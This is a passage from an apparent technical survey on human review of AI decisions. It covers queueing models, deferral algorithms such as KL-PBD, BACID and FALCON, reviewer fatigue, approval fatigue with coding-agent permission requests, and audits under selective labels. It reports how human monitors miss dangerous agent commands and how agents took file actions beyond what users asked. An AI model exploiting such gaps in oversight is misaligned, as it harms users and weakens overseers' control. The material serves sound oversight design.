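Besanson compares the average wait for review with the action's *reversibility window*, the time within which the action can still be undone without growing cost. If the average wait is longer, the escalation is "structurally too slow", and the operator must hire more reviewers, escalate fewer cases or block the action. An operator therefore has to choose the escalation rule and the number of reviewers together. In Besanson's example, an agent must get approval for any purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if nobody answers within ten minutes.

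Comparing the average wait with the ten-minute window is too lenient, however. With four reviewers at 80% load, cases wait 4.5 minutes on average, but under the same assumptions about 16% wait longer than ten minutes if reviewers take them in order of arrival. To bring that below 1%, the operator would have to keep arrivals to about 21 an hour, roughly half of what the team can handle. These figures leave out the review itself, which takes another six minutes on average and must also fit within the window.

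### Work that comes back

The formulas so far assume that a finished case stays finished. In *Queue & AI* (2026), Bartolucci and Vivo drop this assumption. They model a team that either does each task by hand or checks a draft that an AI system has produced. Checking takes $r$ hours. With probability $p(r)$, an error escapes and returns later as rework, which takes $\mu_R$ hours on average. If tasks arrive at rate $\lambda$ and the team supplies $C$ hours of attention per hour, the queue for AI-drafted work is stable only if

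$$\lambda\,\big(r + p(r)\,\mu_R\big) < C$$

A reviewer who gets nine cases an hour and spends six minutes on each is busy for 54 minutes of every hour. If 5% of the cases come back and need 15 minutes each, rework adds almost seven minutes, so the total exceeds an hour and the queue keeps growing.

Decisions that no one reviewed can also come back to reviewers, and the running example has 99,800 of these a day. If one in a thousand leads to a complaint that takes a reviewer six minutes, complaints take up ten hours a day, half the review budget. The operator should subtract this time from the budget before working out how many cases it can defer.

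AI drafts can also help an overloaded team keep up, but only if checking and rework together take less time than doing the task by hand. Suppose 1.1 tasks arrive each hour, each takes an hour by hand, and the team can supply only one hour of work per hour. If checking and rework take 0.85 hours per AI draft, the team has to use AI drafts for at least 61% of tasks to stabilise the queue.

Stability doesn't guarantee short waits. For reviews of any length, the average wait is

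$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+v}{2}\cdot\frac{m}{C}$$

where $m$ is the average attention a task needs and $v$ is the variance of that time divided by the square of its average. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual work that takes an hour on average, with $v = 0.10$, to AI-assisted work that takes 0.85 hours on average, with $v = 1.25$. Most AI-assisted tasks take half an hour, but 15% return for a long correction. At one task every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes with manual work and 42 minutes with AI, although the AI saves time on the average task. They call this the *variance wedge*. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the manual team is so close to its limit that the time saved matters more, and the AI route has the shorter wait.

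The same formula applies to value questions, which can take far longer to decide than questions of fact. If a reviewer gets eight routine cases an hour, each exactly six minutes long, the average wait is 12 minutes. Replacing one routine case an hour with an hour-long moral dilemma every ten hours on average keeps the total workload the same but raises the average wait to 25 minutes, because everything that arrives during the dilemma has to wait for it. If a dilemma can wait until tomorrow, as a family's request for a dead relative's messages usually can, the operator should schedule a separate time for it.

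Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how carefully a reviewer should check drafts when others are waiting. Let $\theta$ be the loss from delaying the queue by using more of the reviewer's time, $K$ the loss from an escaped error and $\kappa$ the rate at which checking removes errors. A draft is worth checking only if its risk of error is above $\theta/(\kappa K)$. This threshold rises with congestion. In one of their calculations, a shift towards riskier drafts raised it from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer stopped checking drafts with a 25% chance of error. The reviewer skips these drafts because time spent on one delays the others, not because of fatigue or carelessness, so telling reviewers to be more thorough would only lengthen the queue.

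### Deferring by backlog and time left

If adding a case to the review queue does more harm when the queue is long, the operator should defer fewer cases at those times. *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) derives such a rule for patients who may join a queue for treatment. The best policy admits a patient when the benefit exceeds a threshold that depends on the queue's length. It may therefore turn away someone whom treatment would help, because a later patient would benefit more from the place.

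*To Defer or Not to Defer?* applies this idea to language models that answer questions with help from experts. In each round a question may arrive, and the model gives an answer with one of $K$ confidence levels. Let $h_j$ be the model's accuracy at level $j$. The penalty is $c_e$ for a wrong answer, $c_{\text{exp}}$ for a deferral, and $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round for each question in the queue. The experts are always right, but the number of questions they finish in a round varies at random.

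The best policy compares the expected cost of an error with the *marginal cost of deferral*, $M_t(b)$, where $b$ is the number of questions already waiting in round $t$:

$$\text{defer if}\quad c_e(1-h_j) > M_t(b)$$

The marginal cost is $c_{\text{exp}}$ plus the expected increase in all future costs from adding one more question to the queue. The operator can calculate it by working backwards from the last round, where the only future cost is that of clearing the queue. In each earlier round, the future cost also includes the effect on later decisions. If reviewers make mistakes too, the operator compares the marginal cost with the gain from review instead of the expected cost of an error.

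In the paper's experiments, the backlog strongly affects which questions the best policy defers. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral and 0.03 for a round of waiting, and the experts finished a question in 35% of rounds. The queue had room for eight questions, and once it was full the model's answer stood. In the last round, the best policy defers any question on which the model's accuracy is below 69% if the queue is empty, 35% if four questions are waiting, and 9% if seven are waiting.

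Time left matters because each deferral leaves less review capacity for later questions. The cut-off is highest at the end, when no more questions will arrive. An operator whose reviewers go home at six can defer more freely at half past five than at noon with the same backlog, provided someone will stay to clear the queue.

### KL-PBD

The operator usually doesn't know the accuracies $h_j$ and can learn them only from questions that experts have answered, which is the problem of selective labels. The labels also arrive late, after each question has waited in the queue. If the model gets the first few questions at some confidence level right by luck, an algorithm that relied on its average accuracy so far would stop deferring questions at that level and would never collect the labels needed to correct the estimate.

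The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by assuming the worst accuracy that the evidence still allows. In each round it does the following:

1. It adds any new expert answers to the record for each confidence level.
2. For each level, it calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy.
3. It works out the marginal cost of deferral as if these lower bounds were the true accuracies.
4. It defers the new question if the expected cost of an error, at the lower bound, exceeds that marginal cost.

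The lower bound for level $j$ is the smallest accuracy $q$, no higher than the observed average $\hat h_j$, that satisfies

$$N_j\,\text{kl}(\hat h_j, q) \le \log T + \log\log T, \qquad \text{kl}(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

where $N_j$ is the number of expert answers received for that level and $T$ is the total number of rounds. The function kl measures how surprising an average of $p$ would be if the true rate were $q$. With 100,000 rounds, 20 correct answers out of 20 give a lower bound of only 50%, so the algorithm may still defer such questions when the queue is short. After 39 out of 39 the bound reaches 70%, above the highest cut-off in the experiments, and the algorithm accepts the model's answers at that level.

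The *regret* of the algorithm is its expected extra cost compared with the best policy that knows all the accuracies. Regret grows no faster than $K\log T/\gamma$ if each level's accuracy is either equal to or at least $\gamma$ away from each cut-off that the best policy might use. Without that condition, it grows no faster than about $\sqrt{KT}$. At that rate, four times as many questions roughly double the total regret and halve the extra cost per question. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve much on these growth rates in general.

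The growth rates give little indication of how large the regret is at the start. With the costs above, 21 equally common confidence levels and 100,000 rounds, the worst-case bound is about 23,000, or almost a quarter of a wrong answer per question. The experiments are a better guide to performance over that many rounds.

The experiments used two small Qwen models (about 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters) and three question sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical examinations). Each model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence level was the number of answers that matched the most common one. Agreement was a useful sign of accuracy on the mathematics questions but almost useless on the medical ones. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

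KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of KL-PBD, had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and dataset, as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's. A simple alternative that took the observed agreement rate at face value was competitive on mathematics, but on the medical questions its regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a failure the theory predicts. Algorithms that ignored the queue generally did far worse when experts were slow, but accounting for the queue brought no benefit when experts answered every question before the next arrived.

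These tests used answer keys as the experts and could send them up to 35% of the questions, 175 times the share in the running example. Learning is much harder with fewer reviews. If each of the 21 levels needed 39 reviews, the total would be 819, more than four days' work for a team that does 200 a day. An operator with so few reviews should use fewer levels or start from past records.

### BACID

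Lykouris and Weng designed BACID (Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay), a content moderation algorithm that needs no forecast of arrivals or reviewing capacity. The system immediately keeps or removes each post, then decides whether to queue it for a reviewer, who can reverse the initial decision.

Each post has a harm $c$ per period, which is negative if the post does more good than harm. The system must decide whether to keep a post using only its type $k$ and the distribution of harm within that type. If it keeps the post, the expected loss per period is the average harm from posts it should have removed, $\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)]$. If it removes the post, the expected loss is the average benefit from posts it should have kept, $\mathbb{E}[\max(-c,0)]$. The system chooses the action with the smaller expected loss, $r_k$. People go on viewing a type-$k$ post for $\ell_k$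 periods, so leaving it unreviewed loses $r_k\ell_k$ on average. Lykouris and Weng call this the *idiosyncrasy loss*, because it comes from differences between posts of the same type.

Many platforms send reviewers the posts whose average harm is close to zero. This works if harm varies equally within every type of post, but otherwise it can waste reviews. Suppose that every post of one type has a harm of exactly 0.1. The system is right to remove all of these posts, so a reviewer would never change the decision. In another type, 90% of posts have a harm of −2 and 10% have a harm of 8. The average is −1, so the system keeps them all, and each unreviewed post causes an average of 0.8 in avoidable harm per period. Reviewers should spend their time on the second type, although its average is further from zero.

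A reviewed post causes losses too, since an initial mistake stands until someone gets to it. BACID estimates the cost of this delay from $Q_k(t)$, the number of type-$k$ posts already waiting, and sends a new post to the queue if

$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k(t), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K\,\ell_{\max}}}$$

where $K$ is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime. In one of their simulations, two types of post each had a lifetime of 500 periods, and the values of $r_k$ were about 0.08 and 0.35. The left side is then about 1.3 for the first type and 5.5 for the second. A post of the first type joins the queue only if at most one other is waiting, while a post of the second type joins if there are at most five.

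The queue length therefore acts as a shadow price. If reviewers fall behind, the queue grows and only posts with more at stake can join. The queue shrinks when more reviewers come on duty, which lowers the shadow price without anyone having to revise a threshold.

BACID chooses the next post for review by multiplying the number of waiting posts of each type by the number a reviewer can handle per hour. It then takes the oldest post from the type with the highest product. If six texts are waiting and a reviewer can do ten an hour, the product is 60. If eight videos are waiting and a reviewer can do five an hour, the product is 40, so a text goes next. Harm affects this choice only indirectly, because more harmful types can build up longer queues.

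An operator with a few very important cases may prefer to have them reviewed first. With one reviewer and nine arrivals an hour, five of them worth 50 points, giving those five priority cuts their average wait from 54 minutes to 11 but raises the average wait for the other four to 108 minutes.

### What BACID guarantees

Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with an idealised planner that has the same reviewing capacity but incurs no loss while its chosen posts wait. They first use an example to show how badly two simple policies can do. One post arrives every period, and the single reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. The planner has half the posts reviewed. A system that defers nothing loses twice as much as the planner. A system that defers everything loses at least a third more than the planner, because the queue keeps growing until the reviewer spends time on posts that people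 have stopped viewing.

For both policies, the gap from the planner grows in proportion to the lifetime of the posts. BACID's gap per period grows no faster than

$$w\sqrt{K\,\ell_{\max}} + K$$

up to a constant factor. If posts live four times as long, this limit roughly doubles. They also prove that no deterministic policy with a fixed rule can avoid a gap that grows with $\sqrt{\ell_{\max}}$ in the worst case.

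The planner may move reviewing capacity within a window of length $w$. Suppose all posts arrive in the morning and expire before the reviewers start in the evening. A planner who could use evening capacity for morning posts would lose nothing, and no real policy can match that. A short window rules out such comparisons, so the guarantee is stronger when $w$ is small.

The simulation with the two types of post had nine reviewers for 4,000 periods, then two for the next 1,000, and repeated this cycle for 500,000 periods. BACID's gap stayed close to zero at every lifetime from 50 to 500 periods, while the gaps of the five alternatives were much larger and generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. One alternative was given the arrival rates and the number of reviewers in every period but didn't take the queue into account. Its poor result suggests that an operator who has to choose between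 a good forecast and a live count of waiting cases should prefer the count.

The reviewers in this simulation could handle about 63% of all posts and made no mistakes, and the algorithm knew exactly how harm varied within each type. The test therefore supports the way BACID handles congestion, but it does not show how well BACID would choose the best 0.2% of cases from rough estimates.

### When the system has to learn what is harmful

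Lykouris and Weng also consider a system that starts without knowing how harmful each type of post is. They show that using optimistic estimates of a review's benefit, as is usual in bandit problems and as the knapsack algorithms do, can fail completely when the system also learns how to classify posts from the same reviews.

In one example, half of all text posts are harmful, and they keep getting views for a long time. Among videos, 95% are harmful, but they stop getting views soon after they are posted. Reviewing a video gains less than reviewing a text post, even by the most optimistic estimate, so the text queue is always longer and reviewers never reach a video. With no labels for videos, the system estimates their average harm as zero and leaves them all up. A few reviews would have given the system enough labels to learn to remove the rest, even though each review has little value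 for the video reviewed.

OLBACID, the learning version, adds a second queue that holds at most one post at a time. A post enters this queue if the system can't yet tell whether posts of its type are harmful on average, and reviewers take it before any other post. In a simulation with 100,000 periods, the optimistic version sent no videos to review, whereas OLBACID learned early that videos were harmful. The difference in loss between the two was greatest when videos had moderately long lifetimes. When videos had very short lifetimes, the mistakes did little damage, and when their lifetimes were closer to those of texts, the optimistic version began to send videos to review too.

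OLBACID keeps separate estimates and queues for each type, which becomes impractical when posts have hundreds of features and hardly any two are alike. A third version, COLBACID, learns how harm depends on the features, so a review of one post also improves the estimates for similar ones. It groups posts in the queue by how long they take to review. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of types, but in the worst case the gap grows with $\ell_{\max}^{2/3}$ instead of $\ell_{\max}^{1/2}$, even after a long period of learning.

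If reviewers disagree about what is acceptable, OLBACID's priority queue may keep sending them a type of post whose average verdict is close to zero. Its rule limits this, because posts of that type stop entering the queue once the estimate is precise enough to show that the average is near zero. The operator still has to decide whether the reviewers' average verdict should determine what is acceptable.

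## How reviewers' judgment changes with their workload

The budget of 200 reviews comes from dividing 20 hours by six minutes per case, and every calculation so far has treated a reviewer's 50th case of the day like the first. But reviewers don't have to spend six minutes on a case, and they can clear many more cases than they can judge well. Someone who clicked "approve" every five seconds could clear all 200 cases in 17 minutes, and the operator would see an empty queue.

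If reviewers' judgment gets worse as they review more cases in a day, each deferral makes them slightly less reliable on every later case that day. The best number of deferrals may then be lower than the number reviewers have time for.

### When fewer reviews recover more

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models a tiring reviewer with a simple curve:

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

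Here $r(\ell)$ is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action if it is the $\ell$th action they review, and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. If $C = 25$, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th review, and stays there.

Suppose the four reviewers in the running example tire in this way. Each gets 25 cases worth 50 points and 25 worth 5 points, in random order, and an inattentive reviewer lets the system's decision stand, which gains nothing. Average reliability is 87%, and the team recovers 4,785 points instead of 5,500. If the operator deferred only the 100 50-point cases, the team would recover 5,000 points with half the reviews. The team recovers the most, about 5,050 points, when each reviewer gets 31 cases, which leaves 76 reviews unused. Beyond 31, adding a 5-point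 case lowers reliability on the 50-point cases enough to lose more points than the case adds.

Reviewing the large cases first would recover 5,370 points and use all 200 reviews. The operator can do this only if the cases can wait until the whole day's batch has arrived.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* applies its curve to 125 actions by coding agents. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. A guard escalated every action that scored above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if the guard allowed it or the reviewer missed it.

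| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result comes from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve and no human reviewers. The best rate is below 100% because of the shape of that curve. The 64% is also specific to this test, because the set was deliberately full of hard cases, so 83 of its 125 actions were labeled dangerous. Real agents mostly propose harmless actions, so the best rate for them is probably far lower.

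### FALCON

A fixed cap on reviews ignores how the reviewer's condition changes during a shift. FALCON, a method that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, propose, takes account of the reviewer's workload in every deferral decision. Its fatigue curve has a warm-up phase and a decline:

$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\rho_1}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho \le \rho_1 \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_2)}} & \text{if } \rho > \rho_1 \end{cases}$$

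Here $w(\rho)$ is the reviewer's accuracy after $\rho$ reviews. It rises from $w_0$ to $w_{\text{peak}}$ over the first $\rho_1$ reviews, then falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The fall is steepest at $\rho_2$ reviews, and $k$ sets how sudden it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after ten reviews, and is still 98% after 50. It drops to 85% after 75 reviews and 72% after 100.

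The policy bases each decision on the current case and the number of reviews done so far, which rises by one with each deferral. The reviewer doesn't recover during a session but starts the next one fresh. Because each deferral affects all later ones in the session, Zhang and colleagues train the policy by reinforcement learning, using the results of many simulated sessions. The aim is to maximise correct decisions while keeping the deferral rate between a lower and an upper bound, which they set at 55% and 65% for a coverage of about 40%.

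Each bound has its own penalty weight, which is adjusted during training. If the policy defers too often, the weight on the upper bound rises and discourages deferral. If it defers too rarely, the weight on the lower bound rises and sends more cases to the human. The lower bound is useful for comparing methods at the same coverage, but an operator should normally leave it out because it can force a tired reviewer to take cases that the AI would decide better.

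Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday photographs in 100 categories (Cifar100), slides of colon tissue, microscope images of mouse bone, and photographs labelled with emotions. Each session had 200 images for Cifar100 and 100 for the other datasets. They measured average accuracy over all levels of coverage and compared FALCON with four methods that assume the expert's performance stays constant. FALCON scored 74.0% on Cifar100, compared with 71.0% for the best alternative. Its lead was 0.9 percentage points on the colon slides, 1.1 on the emotion photographs and 1.5 on the bone images.

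On Cifar100 they also varied how quickly the simulated reviewer tired, and trained each method on the pattern it would face:

| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best method that assumes a constant expert |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate throughout | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Tires normally | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

FALCON's advantage is small when the reviewer hardly tires and grows to five points when their accuracy collapses. It also stayed ahead on fatigue patterns it was not specifically trained on. Zhang and colleagues separately tested one of the older methods with a memory of past cases added, but without FALCON's training method. The memory improved accuracy when the AI handled most cases but reduced it when people did.

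All the reviewers were simulated. Their chance of error depended only on how many cases they had done, not on how hard the image was, and every case was equally tiring. The scores average over all levels of coverage, whereas the four reviewers in the running example see only 50 cases each. On the example curve above, a reviewer is still near their peak after 50 cases.

### Evidence from radiology

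To check their curves against real people, Zhang and colleagues used a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, covers routine screening of more than a million women in England by 360 experts, and the share of women in whom the experts found cancer did not change significantly over 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more.

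The experts did call fewer women back for further tests as a session went on. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also sped up, from 74 seconds a case to 55. In part of the data, two experts had read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so easier cases at the end don't explain it.

In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, the radiologists detected 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms over the first 100 cases. Both results fit a change in the *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence a person needs before calling something a problem. A higher threshold reduces false alarms and may increase misses, even if the person can tell healthy from diseased tissue as well as before. The change seems to have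 caused few or no extra missed cancers in England, but it caused some in Norway.

A moving threshold is a separate problem for value questions, because a clerk who becomes stricter or more lenient during the morning will treat two customers with the same excuse differently, and no later test result will reveal the inconsistency.

Studies of whole shifts are less reassuring. *Fatigue in radiology* reviews an analysis of 2.9 million examinations in which longer shifts and higher volumes were each associated with more major discrepancies (serious differences between readings). In a smaller study of ten trainee radiologists working more than ten hours in a row, the rate of major discrepancies was 2% in the last two hours and 1% earlier. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, radiologists' errors peak between 10 and 12 hours into a shift.

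Findings on night work are mixed. The same review cites major discrepancy rates of 0.23% overnight and 0.15% by day for some types of scan, but 0.14% and 0.13% for others. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes an emergency department where reports needed correction slightly less often at night, though the difference was not significant. The night staff there had about 20 reports an hour instead of 26, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift.

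Control over the pace may explain part of the conflict. The English experts spent as long as they liked on each case and chose their own breaks. Wartime radar operators could not choose when signals appeared or vanished, and they missed more after 30 to 45 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance declined over time only when bags came quickly. This suggests that twelve-hour shifts, or a quota that sets the pace, are a bigger concern than the 50th case in a five-hour shift.

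### Rare mistakes are easy to miss

Even a rested reviewer may miss a rare problem. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers were no less affected than novices. The effect was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects,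 so the average may be too high.

This matters for cases like the deletion of a customer's records (case B in the earlier ranking), where the system was wrong only 2% of the time but each mistake lost 500 points. If the reviewer still wrongly reverses 1% of the system's correct decisions but now misses 30% of its mistakes, the gain from review falls from 5 points to 2.1.

Airports insert images of fake weapons among the scans of real bags, which makes targets less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea with letters on a screen. Inserting known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had found them reduced misses, mainly for the kind of target inserted. Testing fraud analysts with fake invoices therefore probably would not make them better at spotting stolen identities.

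In the running example, giving each reviewer five test cases a day would replace 20 reviews worth 5 points each and reduce the points the team recovers by 100, or about 2%. The operator could use the results to measure the team's own fatigue. After 20 working days there would be 400 results, enough to reliably detect a rise in misses from 20% in the first half of the shift to 33% in the second.

### Developers who approve almost everything

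The rare-target studies give reason to worry about the conditions under which developers use AI agents. The agent repeatedly asks for permission, almost every request is harmless, and the developer is trying to get something else done. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result *approval fatigue*, when people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

The best measurement of how workload affects reviewers' judgment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Anthropic's coding agent and replaced the text of one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

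Anthropic was promoting an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. But these facts don't easily explain a result this low. Testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, so most of the problem was there from the start. Simulations that begin with a perfect or nearly perfect reviewer omit this high initial miss rate. On this evidence, asking for fewer reviews in each session might raise detection from 5% back to 17%, but no higher.

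If reviewers did as badly on case B, missing 86% of the system's mistakes and wrongly reversing 1% of its correct decisions, review would lose 3.5 points per case.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful person would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, which a developer can judge, and plans come up far less often than requests to run a single command. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because some rejections are probably changes of mind rather than corrections of mistakes.

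Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so reviewers may stay more attentive when the risk is obvious.

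People also find ways to check less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated code that passed its tests as correct. Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of requests per session, so a policy that requests review too often can end with no human review at all. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

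Over months, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to review well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation weakens the critical judgment that oversight requires. They recommend rotating staff, training people to notice fatigue, and giving them work that preserves their expertise. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test whether these measures work for people who oversee agents.

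### How filtering changes what reviewers see

A deferral policy also determines how often a reviewer sees a mistake. Suppose the system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who checked 50 random decisions a day would find one mistake every 20 days on average, and would soon stop expecting any. If the policy instead picked cases on which the system is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer would see ten mistakes a day on average. The rare-target experiments suggest that the reviewer would miss a smaller share of the mistakes in the second case.

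An experiment with AI agents found no such improvement. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In another group, a language model let eight necessary actions through and asked people only about the other ten. This raised the share of unwanted actions among those people reviewed from 39% to 70%, but they blocked only 53.9% of the seven.

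This is weak evidence against filtering. The groups had 34 and 44 people, so a difference of six points could easily be chance. Unwanted actions were common in both groups, and 18 decisions are too few to tire anyone. Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants had plain descriptions of each action and nothing else to do, but they also judged different actions, so it is hard to say which of these explains the gap.

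Filtering can also make the work harder by removing the easy cases that give reviewers lighter work between difficult decisions. An average of six minutes per case, measured on a mixed caseload, will then be too short, and reviewers will have to hurry if the daily quota stays the same. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that radiologists who double their reading speed are 25% more likely to overlook something. After introducing a filter, the operator should measure review times again and lower the quota if reviews now take longer.

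A filtered queue can also affect how reviewers judge cases outside it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, found that how common disease was in one set of images influenced people's decisions about the next set. A moderator who spends the morning on posts the system flagged may be too suspicious of ordinary posts in the afternoon.

On value questions, filtering may even change what reviewers count as a problem. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As examples of one category became rarer, people began to include milder ones. If software removes blatant abuse automatically, moderators will see less of it and may start to treat merely rude posts as abuse. In the experiments, telling people the right answer after each case prevented this shift but caused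 the opposite one, so that they overlooked rare cases. Giving moderators such feedback would also require an agreed standard of what counts as abuse.

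## Auditing the decisions no one reviewed

The operator in the running example learns from 200 reviews a day how the system did on the reviewed cases, but learns little about the other 99,800 decisions, which went unreviewed because they looked safe or unimportant.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described the same difficulty in bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes all come from people a judge was willing to trust. Under a deferral policy, the labels are *selective* in that the operator learns the right answer only for cases that humans reviewed.

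Some mistakes are discovered even without review. If a bank lets a fraudulent purchase through, the cardholder will probably complain. But as Leitão and colleagues point out, the bank can observe fraud only in purchases it didn't decline, so it may never learn which of its refusals were wrong. On value questions, no later event reveals the right answer, whichever way the decision went.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls testing a lending model on the past decisions of human loan officers. Repayment records showed which decision was right when the officers had lent and the model would have refused, but there were no such records when the officers had refused and the model would have lent. Without further assumptions, the uncertainty about the model's performance grows in proportion to the share of cases that can't be checked. If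 an operator reviews 0.2% of decisions and assumes nothing about the rest, the overall error rate could be almost anything between 0 and 100%.

### Mistakes that never reach a reviewer

Suppose 300 of the system's 100,000 daily decisions concern customers who missed a refund deadline because they were caring for a sick relative. The system refuses all of these claims and estimates its chance of error at 1%. A panel appointed by the shop would pay every one. If a wrong refusal loses the shop 10 points, reviewing such a claim would gain nearly 10 points, twice the shadow price. But the system estimates the gain at 0.1 points at most, so none of these claims reaches a reviewer, and the shop loses 3,000 points a day.

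The mistake persists because the system also ranks the claims for review. It misjudges what the shop owes these customers, so it refuses their claims and also rates them as safe. A separate model or a fixed rule might rank these claims higher, although it would miss other cases.

The operator can't easily correct for this afterwards. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard adjustments for a skewed sample often fail under selective labels, even if the data include everything that influenced the human decisions. A common adjustment is to give extra weight to reviewed cases that resemble the unreviewed ones, but it can't work here because no reviewed case resembles the carers' claims. A model trained on these records to predict reviewers' decisions would also have no examples of such claims.

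Medical researchers have long known of a similar problem, called *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how it arises when doctors select only some patients for the definitive test for a disease. Evaluating a diagnostic model on those patients alone can badly misrepresent its performance on all patients.

Even KL-PBD, the cautious queueing algorithm from *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, could miss this mistake because it keeps only one accuracy estimate per confidence level. If the 300 claims were among 50,000 decisions at the highest level, they would lower that level's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, and the algorithm could accept all 50,000 decisions, including the 300 errors.

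### What random audits can establish

The remedy is to spend part of the budget on *audits*, reviews of decisions picked at random, however safe they look. With 20 audits a day, an auditor would see a carer's claim about once every 17 days and would have an 84% chance of seeing at least one within 30 days. The auditor could then look for similar claims, and the operator could correct the system for all of them.

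Audits also limit how high the error rate can plausibly be. If the system is wrong in a share $p$ of decisions, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random audits is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ clean audits the operator can be 95% confident that

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

Auditing 20 decisions a day for 30 days gives 600 audits. If the auditors find no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.5%, which still allows about 500 errors a day. If they find one error, the upper limit rises to about 0.8%.

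| Error rate to rule out | Errors a day at that rate | Clean audits needed | Time at 20 audits a day | Time at 200 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 500 | 600 | 30 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 5 months | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 300,000 | 41 years | 4 years |

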